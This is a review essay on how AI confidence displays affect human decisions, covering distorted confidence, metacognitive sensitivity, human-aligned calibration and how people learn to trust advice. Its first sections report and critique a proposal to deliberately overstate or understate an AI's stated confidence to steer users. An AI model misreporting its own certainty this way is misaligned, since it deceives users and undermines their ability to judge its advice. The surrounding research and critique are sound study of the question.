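Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of one diagnosis, and a calibrated AI with separate evidence is 75% sure of the only alternative. The combined evidence narrowly favors switching. But she overvalues her own opinion and takes advice only when its stated confidence exceeds hers by more than ten points, so she keeps her answer. If the AI had overstated its confidence as 81%, she would have made the better decision.

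Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, use a rule like hers to argue that developers should fit an AI's confidence to the people who will read it. Overstating confidence should reduce conservatism bias in people who give the AI's advice too little weight, and understating confidence should reduce automation bias in people who give the advice too much. Other critics would keep calibration but think it isn't enough.

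### Distorted confidence

Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people four kinds of question, each with two possible answers. The questions asked for the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and whether someone in census data earned more than a certain amount. Participants moved a pointer towards one answer, placing it further from the middle the surer they were. They then saw the AI's position on the same scale and could move their pointer again.

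The "AI" was an average of earlier participants' answers. It was right on about 90% of the paintings, 87% of the cities and 78% of the questions in each of the other two tasks. Participants knew the advice was about 80% accurate but never learned whether a particular answer was right.

People moved their pointers only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice at all, and another to predict how far they would move if they did. The networks used the person's first answer and the advice, along with details such as age and education. The researchers then altered the AI's confidence with this formula:

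stated confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α × L + β))

L is the log odds of the AI's original confidence in its answer. With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence doesn't change. Increasing β raises every confidence level, and the lowest ones most. With α = 1 and β = 1, 60% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 96%, and the AI never states less than 73%. A computer search for the values that brought the simulated people closest to the right answers produced a large β. Vodrahalli and colleagues take this to mean that people get little use from advice below a certain level of confidence.

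They then recruited 50 new American participants for each task and randomly showed each person either the AI's original confidence or the altered version. Accuracy rose more with the altered confidence on nearly all the tasks. With British participants, the extra gain was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. For the two countries combined, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

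Vodrahalli and colleagues reported accuracy, certainty in the right answer, and how often people moved their pointers, which people can do without changing their answer. They did not measure either bias. The most likely explanation is that people followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, so conservatism fell and automation bias rose.

For the paintings, people were right 64% of the time unaided. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, the AI was right in about 84% of disagreements, so following it more often would correct about five answers for each right answer lost. For the census questions, the figure is about 60%, or three corrections for every two losses. The gains were indeed larger for paintings and cities than for the other two tasks. In the earlier experiment with photographs of three cities, the AI was only slightly more accurate than the participants, and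 overconfidence did more harm than good.

A smaller follow-up with the paintings suggests that the exact distortion hardly matters. Vodrahalli and colleagues divided 100 people among the original confidence, the fitted distortion, and two versions that showed the same confidence for every answer. After adjustment for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original confidence, 28.5 with the fitted distortion, 29.1 when the AI always showed the equivalent of 97.5% confidence, and 26.5 when it always showed the equivalent of 75%.

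The last result fits poorly with the claim that overconfidence helps, because an AI that is right on 90% of paintings and always states 75% confidence is underconfident. Avoiding very hesitant advice may be enough to help people. But each group had only 23 to 28 people, and the unadjusted gains were closer together and in a different order (10.2, 12.8, 11.2 and 16.6 points).

The original advice may also have been too hesitant about paintings. Vodrahalli and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 7.4 points, but that figure combines all four tasks. The advice had about the same average position on the scale in every task, although it was right much more often about paintings than about incomes. Making it more confident about paintings could therefore have improved its calibration on that task.

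### Objections to distortion

An AI that reports distorted confidence can mislead its users. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge this about their own AI and say their method isn't suitable for practical use at present. In partial defence, they say that people don't fully absorb what a number like 70% means, and that an exaggerated number may be a useful nudge. Fregosi and colleagues also raise concerns about transparency. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis needs to know how likely the AI was to be right, and she can't learn that from a number chosen for its effect on her.

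Distortion may also stop working once people get used to it. If an AI displays 96% whenever its calibrated confidence is 90%, a user who sees enough outcomes can learn to read 96% as 90%. Because the formula preserves the order of the AI's confidence levels, a user who learned the true accuracy behind each number would recover the calibrated numbers and respond to them as she originally did. She might also stop trusting the system. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they treated people as unchanging and gave them no feedback to learn from.

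The distortion is also fitted to one population, American crowdworkers with an average age of about 30. The British results partly answer this objection, but both groups were non-experts who knew less than the AI. An exaggeration that helps such people could hurt radiologists who are as accurate as their AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that a developer could refit the formula, or give serious mistakes more weight when fitting it. That would require a good model of how each new group responds, and even a model that was accurate on average would be wrong for many individuals.

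### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

An AI that always shows the same confidence can persuade people to follow it more often, but it can't help them choose which answers to follow. For that, the AI needs metacognitive sensitivity, meaning its confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that this sensitivity can matter more than the AI's accuracy.

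Suppose two calibrated AIs answer questions that have three or more options, and each is right 70% of the time. The first always states 70% confidence. The second states 95% on half of the questions and 45% on the rest. A person who is right 60% of the time on both halves should always follow the first AI, which makes her right 70% of the time. With the second, she should follow the 95% answers and otherwise keep her own, which makes her right 77.5% of the time, the average of 95% and 60%.

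If her errors are unrelated to the AI's within each half, these are the results for 100 questions:

| | AI that always states 70% | AI that states 95% or 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 28 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Right answers given up after wrong advice | 18 of 18 | 1.5 of 18 |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 77.5% |

Measured by outcomes, the second AI nearly eliminates her automation bias but leaves her with some conservatism, because she now keeps nine wrong answers that the AI could have corrected. But few people follow an AI every time. Someone who followed the first AI in half the cases where they disagreed would correct 14 wrong answers and give up nine correct ones. Using the second AI well would reduce both of that person's biases.

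Li and Steyvers derive a general formula for a person who always knows the best point at which to switch:

final accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (log odds of h − log odds of a) ÷ d − d ÷ 2

Here h is the person's accuracy and a is the AI's. The sensitivity d is the gap between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that the person rejects because the stated confidence is too low, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that she rejects. The first part of the formula covers questions where she keeps her own answer, and the second covers right advice that she accepts.

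To test the theory, Li and Steyvers showed 110 Americans three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. In each of 100 trials, people gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, and then learned the right answer. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each person to one of five AIs.

The table gives sensitivity as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right. The last three columns come from putting each group's initial accuracy into the formula.

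| AI accuracy | AUC | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Ideal accuracy | Right advice ideally followed | Wrong advice ideally rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% | 100% | 0% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% | 83% | 51% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% | 88% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% | 96% | 93% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% | 95% | 95% |

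People did better with more sensitive AIs and came fairly close to the ideal. They could exceed it slightly because the formula assumes that a person is equally likely to be right on every question, whereas real people can often tell which of their answers are doubtful. The last AI was no more accurate than the participants, but people did better with it than with the three less sensitive AIs that were right 66% of the time.

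Li and Steyvers suggest that sensitivity should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. They measured only accuracy, but we can use it to estimate both biases. In the last group, people started with 43 wrong answers per 100, and the AI was right on about 24 of those if its errors were unrelated to theirs. After seeing the advice, people had 21 more right answers per 100. If nearly all of that gain came from taking correct advice, they must have corrected at least 21 of the 24 and given up no more than about three of the 26 right answers that the AI contradicted, so both biases were small.

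The group whose AI gave uninformative confidence can't have avoided both biases nearly as well, because people in it gained only ten right answers per 100. If they corrected 90% of the errors that the AI could have corrected, they must also have lost about 80% of the right answers that the AI contradicted. This evidence is indirect, but it is the best so far that changing AI confidence can reduce both biases together.

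Calibration may still matter. An AI with an AUC of 0.5 is right equally often at every confidence level it states, so it cannot be calibrated if its confidence varies. Some of the improvement across the groups may therefore have come from better calibration. The confidence scale also ran from "purely guessing" to "totally certain", so its numbers weren't direct probabilities of being right.

Sensitivity without calibration can be useless to someone who takes the numbers at face value. If the AI in the worked example stated 55% instead of 95%, and 50% instead of 45%, it would be exactly as sensitive. But a person who was 60% sure of every answer would never follow it, and would stay at 60%, unless she learned that 55% meant 95%.

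Calibration is also much easier to fix than sensitivity, which is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer can correct an AI's average overconfidence by rescaling its numbers after training, but rescaling doesn't improve sensitivity. Li and Steyvers say that improving sensitivity typically requires changes to the model or its training. Greater accuracy doesn't always bring greater sensitivity either. On one reading-comprehension test, the correlation between the two across 102 versions of older open language models was 0.84, but some inaccurate versions were among the more sensitive.

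### Confidence aligned with the person's own

The benefit of a sensitive AI also depends on whether the user is more accurate than the AI on the questions where it states low confidence. Suppose the person in the worked example is right 90% of the time on the half where the AI states 95%, and 30% of the time on the half where it states 45%. Her average is still 60%, but she should now follow the AI on every question, and she gets 70%, the same as with the AI that always states 70%. If she were instead right 30% of the time on the first half and 90% on the second, she would follow the AI only on the first half and get 92.5%.

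In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue that even a perfectly calibrated AI can leave a rational person unable to make the best decisions. By "rational" they mean that higher confidence never makes a person less willing to act. If a doctor treats a patient when she and the AI are each 70% confident that treatment will help, she should also treat one when they are each 80% confident.

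Their smallest example has three levels of confidence for the person and three for the AI. The table illustrates it with 600 patients, divided into groups of 100, and shows how many in each group would benefit from treatment.

| | Doctor's confidence low | Doctor's confidence medium | Doctor's confidence high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI states 40% | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| AI states 50% | no patients | 80 | 20 |
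| AI states 80% | no patients | no patients | 80 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 patients for whom it states 40%, 120 would benefit, and its stated percentages in the other rows are also correct. The doctor's confidence is sensible too, since 20%, 50% and 60% of patients would benefit at her three levels.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should treat the three groups in which 80 patients would benefit, which gives 480 right decisions. But when the AI's confidence is 50%, she would have to treat the patients she feels moderately confident about and refuse the ones she feels highly confident about. A doctor who always counts confidence in favour of treatment can't do that. Her best option is to treat the fourth group as well, which gives 420 right decisions. Using only her own confidence or only the AI's would give 360.

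"Rational" has an unusual meaning here, because a doctor who had seen the table would be right to break the rule. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that she is unlikely to discover such a strange pattern from experience. They concede that their examples are stylised, but reply that a single reversal like the one in the middle row is enough to cause the problem. How often reversals occur in practice, and how much they worsen decisions, is an empirical question.

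The proposed remedy is human alignment, under which the outcome never becomes less likely when the person's confidence and the AI's each rise or stay the same. A developer can achieve it through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the doctor would first report her confidence, and the AI would then give a figure of 20% or 80%. The AI would still be calibrated overall, and she could make 480 right decisions by following its figure.

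This should reduce both biases, because the doctor can use the new number to decide when to change her mind and when to stand firm. But the AI has already combined her confidence with its own in that number, so if she also gives her own opinion weight, she counts it twice. She has to state her confidence before seeing the advice, and her best policy is to state it honestly and then do what the number implies.

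Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for evidence in 15,063 answers from 471 people who did the four tasks used by Vodrahalli and colleagues. The confidence was nearly aligned for the city photographs and least aligned for the census questions. The city task was the only one where people's final answers separated the two possible outcomes better than the advice alone. But the tasks also differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution.

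### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed this with an experiment that varied alignment within a single task, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They stated how likely a card drawn at random from the pile was to be red and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's percentage and could revise both answers before seeing the card. A correct final guess won a point and a wrong one lost a point.

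The AI was calibrated by design. For each percentage it stated, one pile had slightly more red cards and another had slightly fewer. The experimenters controlled alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, when a pile was redder than the AI's number, the selection favoured each black card four to one over each red card. When the pile was less red, it favoured red cards by the same ratio. At a given AI percentage, players therefore tended to feel more confident of red when red was less likely. A second group saw cards biased in the opposite direction, and a third saw an unbiased selection.

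A fourth group saw the same kind of misleading cards as the first, but the experimenters had realigned its AI using data from 302 other players. Each of the four groups had about 100 people before exclusions. The alignment error below is the largest drop in the chance of red when neither the player's confidence nor the AI's fell.

| Group | Largest alignment error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
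| Cards biased towards the AI's number | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Same cards, realigned AI | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Cards biased away from the AI's number | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased cards | 0.06 | 0.055 |

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared players' guesses with the best guess, the colour that made up most of the pile. When players started with the wrong colour, those in the second and third groups moved to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. Better calibration can't explain this, because the least aligned of these three groups had the lowest measured calibration error.

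The different cards might explain it, though. The AI disagreed with first guesses less often in the least aligned group, so it had fewer chances to correct a bad guess. The rate of reaching the best guess after a bad start resembles relative AI reliance (RAIR), but it includes rounds in which the AI supported the bad guess, so players who kept the wrong colour weren't always refusing good advice. In the two better-aligned groups, the AI also misled some players who had started with the best guess.

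The fourth group is a cleaner test because only the AI's confidence changed. Players with the realigned AI did about two percentage points better after both bad and good first guesses. The evidence was strong for good first guesses, which suggests a small reduction in something close to automation bias. For bad first guesses, where conservatism matters, the odds that realignment had helped were only about 2.6 to 1. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a more thorough realignment to have a larger effect, but it would need more data or finer confidence levels.

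The original theory doesn't explain the results very well either. The best rule that never counts confidence against a colour would have worked almost equally well in all the groups, so the impossibility result had little effect in this game. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) suggest in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that alignment might also help by making a good rule easier to learn. They support this with proofs and with algorithms run on existing data, not a new experiment on people.

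### An experiment to decide between them

None of these experiments compares calibrated, aligned and distorted confidence directly. A suitable experiment would give everyone the same questions and the same AI answers, and record each person's first answer and confidence. Only the AI's stated confidence would differ, by random assignment:

- One group would see calibrated confidence that varies from answer to answer.
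- Another would see confidence recalibrated for each level of the person's own confidence.
- A third would see confidence distorted by a formula fitted to other people.
- Two control groups would see a constant number, either the AI's true overall accuracy or something much higher.

The constant true number is calibrated but uninformative, so comparing it with the first group would show what sensitivity adds. Comparing the constant high number with the fitted distortion would show whether fitting does anything that plain exaggeration doesn't.

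The experimenters would need to report separately how many wrong answers people corrected after right advice and how many right answers they gave up after wrong advice. If distortion only makes people more willing to follow the AI, both numbers should rise. If alignment works as its proponents hope, people should correct more wrong answers and give up fewer right ones. Sensible tests would include one AI much more accurate than the participants and another about equally accurate, since distortion has mostly been shown to help with the first kind. The groups would also need to be much larger than those in the card game, where the effect on bad first guesses was uncertain with about 100 people per group.

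The experiment should also show the right answer after each question, last long enough for people to adapt, and include people unlike those whose responses were used to fit the distortion. A lasting advantage for the distorted group, even among these new people, would be strong evidence against calibration as the target. If the advantage disappeared as people learned what the confidence numbers meant, distortion would be of little help to a doctor who uses the same system every day.

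## Whether people read AI confidence correctly and learn to correct it

The case for calibrated confidence depends on people taking the AI's stated confidence literally. If they learn to correct for an AI that overstates its confidence, miscalibration matters mainly when they first start using a system.

### Noticing the problem

The experimenters who varied the AI's calibration in a task using photographs of three cities also tested whether people noticed miscalibration. After ten practice photographs, they asked each participant whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% to 29% of people with a miscalibrated AI answered correctly. Guessing would get 33%, so there is no sign that anyone detected the miscalibration. The experimenters think people assumed the AI's confidence was accurate.

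Participants weren't told which answers were right, so they could judge the AI's confidence only by comparing its answers with their own guesses. Even full feedback would have told them little. The overconfident AI got seven of the ten practice photographs right, while its stated confidence averaged 80%. An AI that was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. Participants would need more than a hundred answers with known outcomes to reliably distinguish a ten-point exaggeration from bad luck, and more still to check each level of confidence separately.

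### Telling people about it

In a second experiment, the same researchers gave 126 new participants the information that those in the first had lacked. Before the practice round, participants read a statement saying whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with a numerical example, and had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. They learned the right answer after every practice photograph, and at the end of the round they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own. They then moved on to the 30 photographs that counted, for which they received no feedback.

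This time, 74% to 76% of people with a miscalibrated AI described it correctly. That is a big improvement, but the question was fairly easy because the experimenters had told participants the answer a few minutes earlier.

Knowing about the overconfidence did change what people did. Misuse, meaning switches to a wrong AI answer, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. But disuse, the failure to switch to a right one, rose from 73.2% to 80.4%. Accuracy rose by 8.0 percentage points after advice, compared with 7.2 points in the first experiment, a difference that could easily be chance. These were the results for all three informed groups:

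| | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Disuse | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 44.9% | 58.8% | 46.1% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

These rates work out to about 5.6 errors corrected by each person with the overconfident AI without a warning, and about 4.1 with one. Their net loss from other revisions, mostly right answers given up for wrong advice, fell from about 3.5 answers to 1.7, so the two changes nearly cancel out.

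Some trade-off was likely, because a warning that the AI is overconfident gives people a reason to follow it less often but doesn't identify which answers to doubt. The warning should still have helped. If people had subtracted ten points from the overconfident AI's stated confidence, they would have had roughly the figures the calibrated AI displayed, and could have matched that group's gain of 12.5 points. Instead they discounted the AI's confidence too much. They lost no more right answers than the calibrated group did, but corrected about 1.6 fewer errors each.

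The wording of the warning may partly explain this result. Its example was an AI with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was ten. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a stated 80% would get 60%, which is below the 65% accuracy people achieved alone, so they would keep their own answer. Subtracting the correct ten points would leave 70%, and they would switch to the AI's answer.

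That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the underconfident group got the opposite message, with the example of an AI that claims 70% and is right 90% of the time. Anyone who added 20 points to a stated 60% should have followed the AI in almost every case. The group switched in 44.9% of cases, compared with 40.5% among people who had received no such message, which is not a reliable difference. The two miscalibrated columns of the table are almost identical, so people who knew that the AI's confidence was off treated an AI that averaged 80% confidence much like one that averaged 60%.

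People seem to have taken "miscalibrated" to mean "not very good". Both groups trusted the AI's predictions less than the calibrated group did, although all three had just seen an AI get seven out of ten right. Trust in the AI's confidence and trust in its predictions were correlated (R = 0.649), and people who trusted the predictions less more often failed to switch. A more useful notice might read "when this AI states 80%, it is right about 70% of the time", which gives people the correction and less reason to conclude that the AI is generally poor. The experimenters didn't test this. They also presented the statement about calibration together with the feedback, so we can't tell which reduced people's trust.

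### Learning from experience

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each, rather than ten practice photographs, and a signal that was much easier to learn. In each trial, people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour the AI had picked as most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was correct, and immediately found out if they were right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's stated confidence could help them judge.

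Li and Steyvers randomly assigned people to one of four AIs. Each AI was right half the time, so always trusting it would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the confidence each AI typically stated and how often people correctly judged whether to trust it.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Accuracy of judgments, trials 1–10 | Accuracy of judgments, trials 41–50 |
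|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, after about nine minutes, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. They also reduced both kinds of error at once, which the warning about the city photographs had failed to do. People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

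They could do this because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A person who knew the best cutoff for each AI would have judged 97% of its answers correctly. When confidence is that informative, both errors come mostly from a misplaced cutoff, and moving it fixes both. In real systems, confidence is rarely this informative.

The "standard" AI was not calibrated either. Given the distributions that Li and Steyvers used, it was right about 96% of the time when it stated 60% confidence, and wrong about 96% of the time when it stated 40%. All participants therefore had to learn that modest differences in stated confidence meant large differences in accuracy. The experiment shows that people can learn a new scale quickly, but not whether they learn faster when the AI's confidence is calibrated.

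### What people updated

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of its accuracy:

log odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

Here b is baseline trust, which applies to every answer, and w is sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence. Someone who takes that confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. People started at about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so when the AI stated 50% confidence, they gave it a 65% chance of being right. They also reacted a little less to changes in confidence than someone who takes it at face value.

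After each trial, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with their estimate and adjusts both values:

error = outcome − estimated accuracy

new b = b + learning rate × error

new w = w + learning rate × error × log odds of stated confidence

Suppose someone with b = 0.6 and w = 0.7 sees the AI state 90% confidence. They think it is about 89% likely to be right, but it is wrong, so the error is −0.89. With the overconfident group's average learning rates after a wrong answer, 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.60. The next time the AI states 90%, the person gives it an 82% chance of being right, a drop of 7 points. When it states 50%, their estimate drops 10 points, from 65% to 55%, so one confident mistake has reduced their trust in the AI's hesitant answers more than in its confident ones.

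This is at least similar to what happened with the city photographs, where people who doubted the AI's confidence also began to doubt its predictions. It did less harm here because further trials corrected it. After right answers, w rose sharply in the overconfident group, so people relied more on differences in confidence and less on the AI's general reputation. By the last trial, b had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, and w had risen to almost 3. Those values imply that people believed the AI when it stated at least about 66% confidence, compared with under 30% at the start. The best cutoff was about 75%.

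The reversed AI was much harder to judge. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of people in that group as non-learners because they judged no more than 60% of the answers correctly over the last 20 trials. In every other group, fewer than 15% were non-learners. The non-learners' sensitivity to confidence did fall to about zero, so they had learned to stop treating high confidence as a sign that an answer was right, but not to treat it as a sign that the answer was wrong.

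According to the model, successful learners in this group adjusted w about 30 times as fast as non-learners after the AI was wrong. This difference explains less than it seems to, because people who ended up with a very different w must have changed it faster. The model also assumes that someone who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right will accept it 80% of the time, so a low w can reflect erratic choices as well as a weak belief.

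### Predicting is not revising

Participants in *Learning to Trust* had no answers of their own to defend. A doctor using AI advice on a scan has to estimate how likely the AI is to be right and how likely she is to be right, then act on the comparison. Li and Steyvers tested only the ability to make the first estimate. A doctor could learn to read the AI's confidence perfectly and still refuse good advice because she overestimates her own accuracy. Her confidence in herself may also shift, since Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's.

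People could also learn to correct for an AI's confidence more slowly when they have their own answer. A doctor who learns that she and an AI both read a scan correctly may attribute the AI's success to an easy scan. If they disagree and she never finds out who was right, she may count the disagreement against the AI. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that their participants couldn't form independent judgments, and that learning would probably be harder with late feedback or none.

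Their earlier experiment with coloured dots included revision and feedback, and people did well enough to suggest they had learned to use the AI's confidence. But the experiment was not designed to vary overconfidence and underconfidence, so it can't show whether people would have corrected for them.

### People who don't update and people who update too little

An average rate of learning, like an average weight of advice, can hide the difference between people who adjust a little and people who don't adjust at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) separated the two groups in data from 240 people who each completed 30 trials with an AI. The data came from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an experiment in which people checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures.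 In each trial, they decided whether to use the AI, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct in future.

The benchmark for these beliefs is a simple form of Bayes's theorem:

new belief = (S × starting belief + AI successes) ÷ (S + AI successes + AI failures)

S measures how firmly the person holds their starting belief, expressed as the number of answers they would have seen to form it. If someone starts at 70% with S = 10, one success should raise their belief to 73%, and one failure should lower it to 64%.

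On average, people moved about half as far as this benchmark requires (a slope of 0.494). But 67.3% of the reports didn't change at all, and among those that did, the slope was 0.949, close to the benchmark. The average looks like ordinary conservatism even though hardly anyone moved about halfway.

Biswas and colleagues warn against reading 0.949 as a learning rate. Selecting only the reports that moved guarantees a stronger response, so the figure doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they do learn. An unchanged report also doesn't prove that nothing changed in the person's mind. Someone who follows the benchmark exactly but reports only in multiples of ten would stay at 70 after the success in the example, appearing not to respond, and drop to 60 after the failure, appearing to overreact.

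Still, some of the flatness was probably real. People who never changed a report in 30 trials began and ended with beliefs that were an average of 29.5 percentage points off the AI's actual accuracy. The others began 30.5 points off and finished 21.1 off. Both groups had seen equally surprising outcomes, so the first group hadn't simply lacked a reason to change. Biswas and colleagues couldn't predict who would never change a report from people's knowledge of AI, their confidence or their general trust in automation. The best predictor of a change was how far the latest outcome differed from what the person expected.

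More of the same feedback should eventually correct someone who adjusts a little after each outcome, but it may do nothing for someone who ignores each outcome as too small to matter. A running total, such as "right on 14 of the last 20", could get that person's attention. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing summaries of this kind.

These findings concern beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy, which is closer to b than to w in the model above. They don't show whether people learn what a stated confidence of 80% means. They also seem to conflict with the fast learning in *Learning to Trust*, but the tasks were very different. In that paper, people had to act on what they had learned in every trial, and confidence was the only thing worth learning. In the task behind these findings, a person could leave a slider unmoved without any obvious penalty and still change how they used the AI.

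### Confidence in words

Most people who consult a language model see an answer and an explanation but no percentage, so they have to judge the model's confidence from the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model internally assigned to its answer. They then showed participants the model's explanation without that number and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

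They compared people with models in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference in how well the model's internal confidence and the reader's confidence match the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model with good metacognitive sensitivity could still fail to convey it to readers if it writes in the same assured tone whether its internal confidence is high or low.

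Steyvers and colleagues found roughly this. When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right and were worse than the models at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This was easier to find because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%, and because most readers knew too little about the subjects to check the answers.

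In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write each explanation in nine versions, combining three lengths with low, medium or high expressed confidence. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation sounded more confident, and also when it was longer, even though longer explanations were no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that both gaps would narrow if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the size of the gaps may be out of date. There is less reason to expect the effect of length to have disappeared, because it comes from how people judge explanations.

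This evidence has the same limitation as *Learning to Trust* for measuring the two biases. People judged an AI's answer without first committing to their own, so we don't know how many right answers they would have abandoned after reading a fluent but wrong explanation. The logic-puzzle experiment did record people's answers before and after the advice, but its AI expressed confidence only in short fixed phrases. Readers may not notice such a phrase in a paragraph of reasoning, which gives them many other things to respond to.

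### Experts who mostly ignored the number

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AIs that outside participants had built. On the bonus questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer for points. The tournaments produced 1,440 of these decisions.

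For one question, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and it correctly answered nitrogen. One AI made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept its answer.

Gor and colleagues report that confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched. One of them also reviewed recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for their revisions. Teams mostly followed the two AIs when they agreed with each other, or relied on their own knowledge of the subject. They cited confidence in only about 2% of cases. When they chose by confidence, they were right slightly more than half the time, but by one of the paper's two counts, that figure comes from about 11 decisions.

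This seems to contradict the experiments in which people followed confidence closely, but the teams had good reason to treat confidence differently. The 16 AIs came from different builders, so 93% from one didn't mean the same as 93% from another. Gor and colleagues found that when people and AIs disagreed, choosing by confidence did little better than chance, so the teams may have been right to ignore the number. Players also had better clues, including a second AI and a written argument from each AI, than anyone in the dot or photograph experiments.

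AI confidence also had less room to affect the team's choices, because in about half of all cases the team had no answer or wasn't sure of one, and it then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The study was observational, so answers with high confidence may have differed in other ways, such as having better explanations. A randomised experiment on the same players could still find an effect of confidence.

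The clues that teams used instead also had problems. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team stayed wrong in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). When one AI gave the right answer and neither repeated the team's wrong one, the team stayed wrong only 2% of the time. Like the readers who were impressed by length, teams also tended to choose explanations for weak reasons, favoring those that contained quotation marks or repeated the question's words, which were weak signs that the answer was right.

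Teams got better with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which the team picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. Some of this may reflect easier choices, since the questions differed between rounds, but players were also learning which AIs to believe. In another part of the game, where AIs could answer without permission, one of them answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to mute it. This sharp drop in baseline trust after one confident mistake is much like what Li and Steyvers's model would predict. Players seem to have learned how much to trust each AI, but there is little sign that they learned to correct its stated confidence.

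### Whether experience is enough

No experiment described so far gives people a miscalibrated AI, lets them learn from outcomes over a long period, and records their answers before and after advice throughout. The experiment with city photographs recorded initial and final answers but gave feedback on only ten practice trials. *Learning to Trust* gave plenty of feedback but recorded no initial answers. An experiment that combined the two designs would do much to settle whether people learn to correct for miscalibrated AI confidence.

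The AIs in such an experiment should be equally accurate and equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, differing only in their general level of confidence. Only half of each group would see the right answer after each trial. Exaggerations of ten points would need a few hundred trials, for the statistical reason given earlier. A final block without feedback would show whether the learning lasts. If experience removes the effects of miscalibration, people with the overconfident AI should by then correct as many errors as people with the calibrated AI and give up no more right answers.

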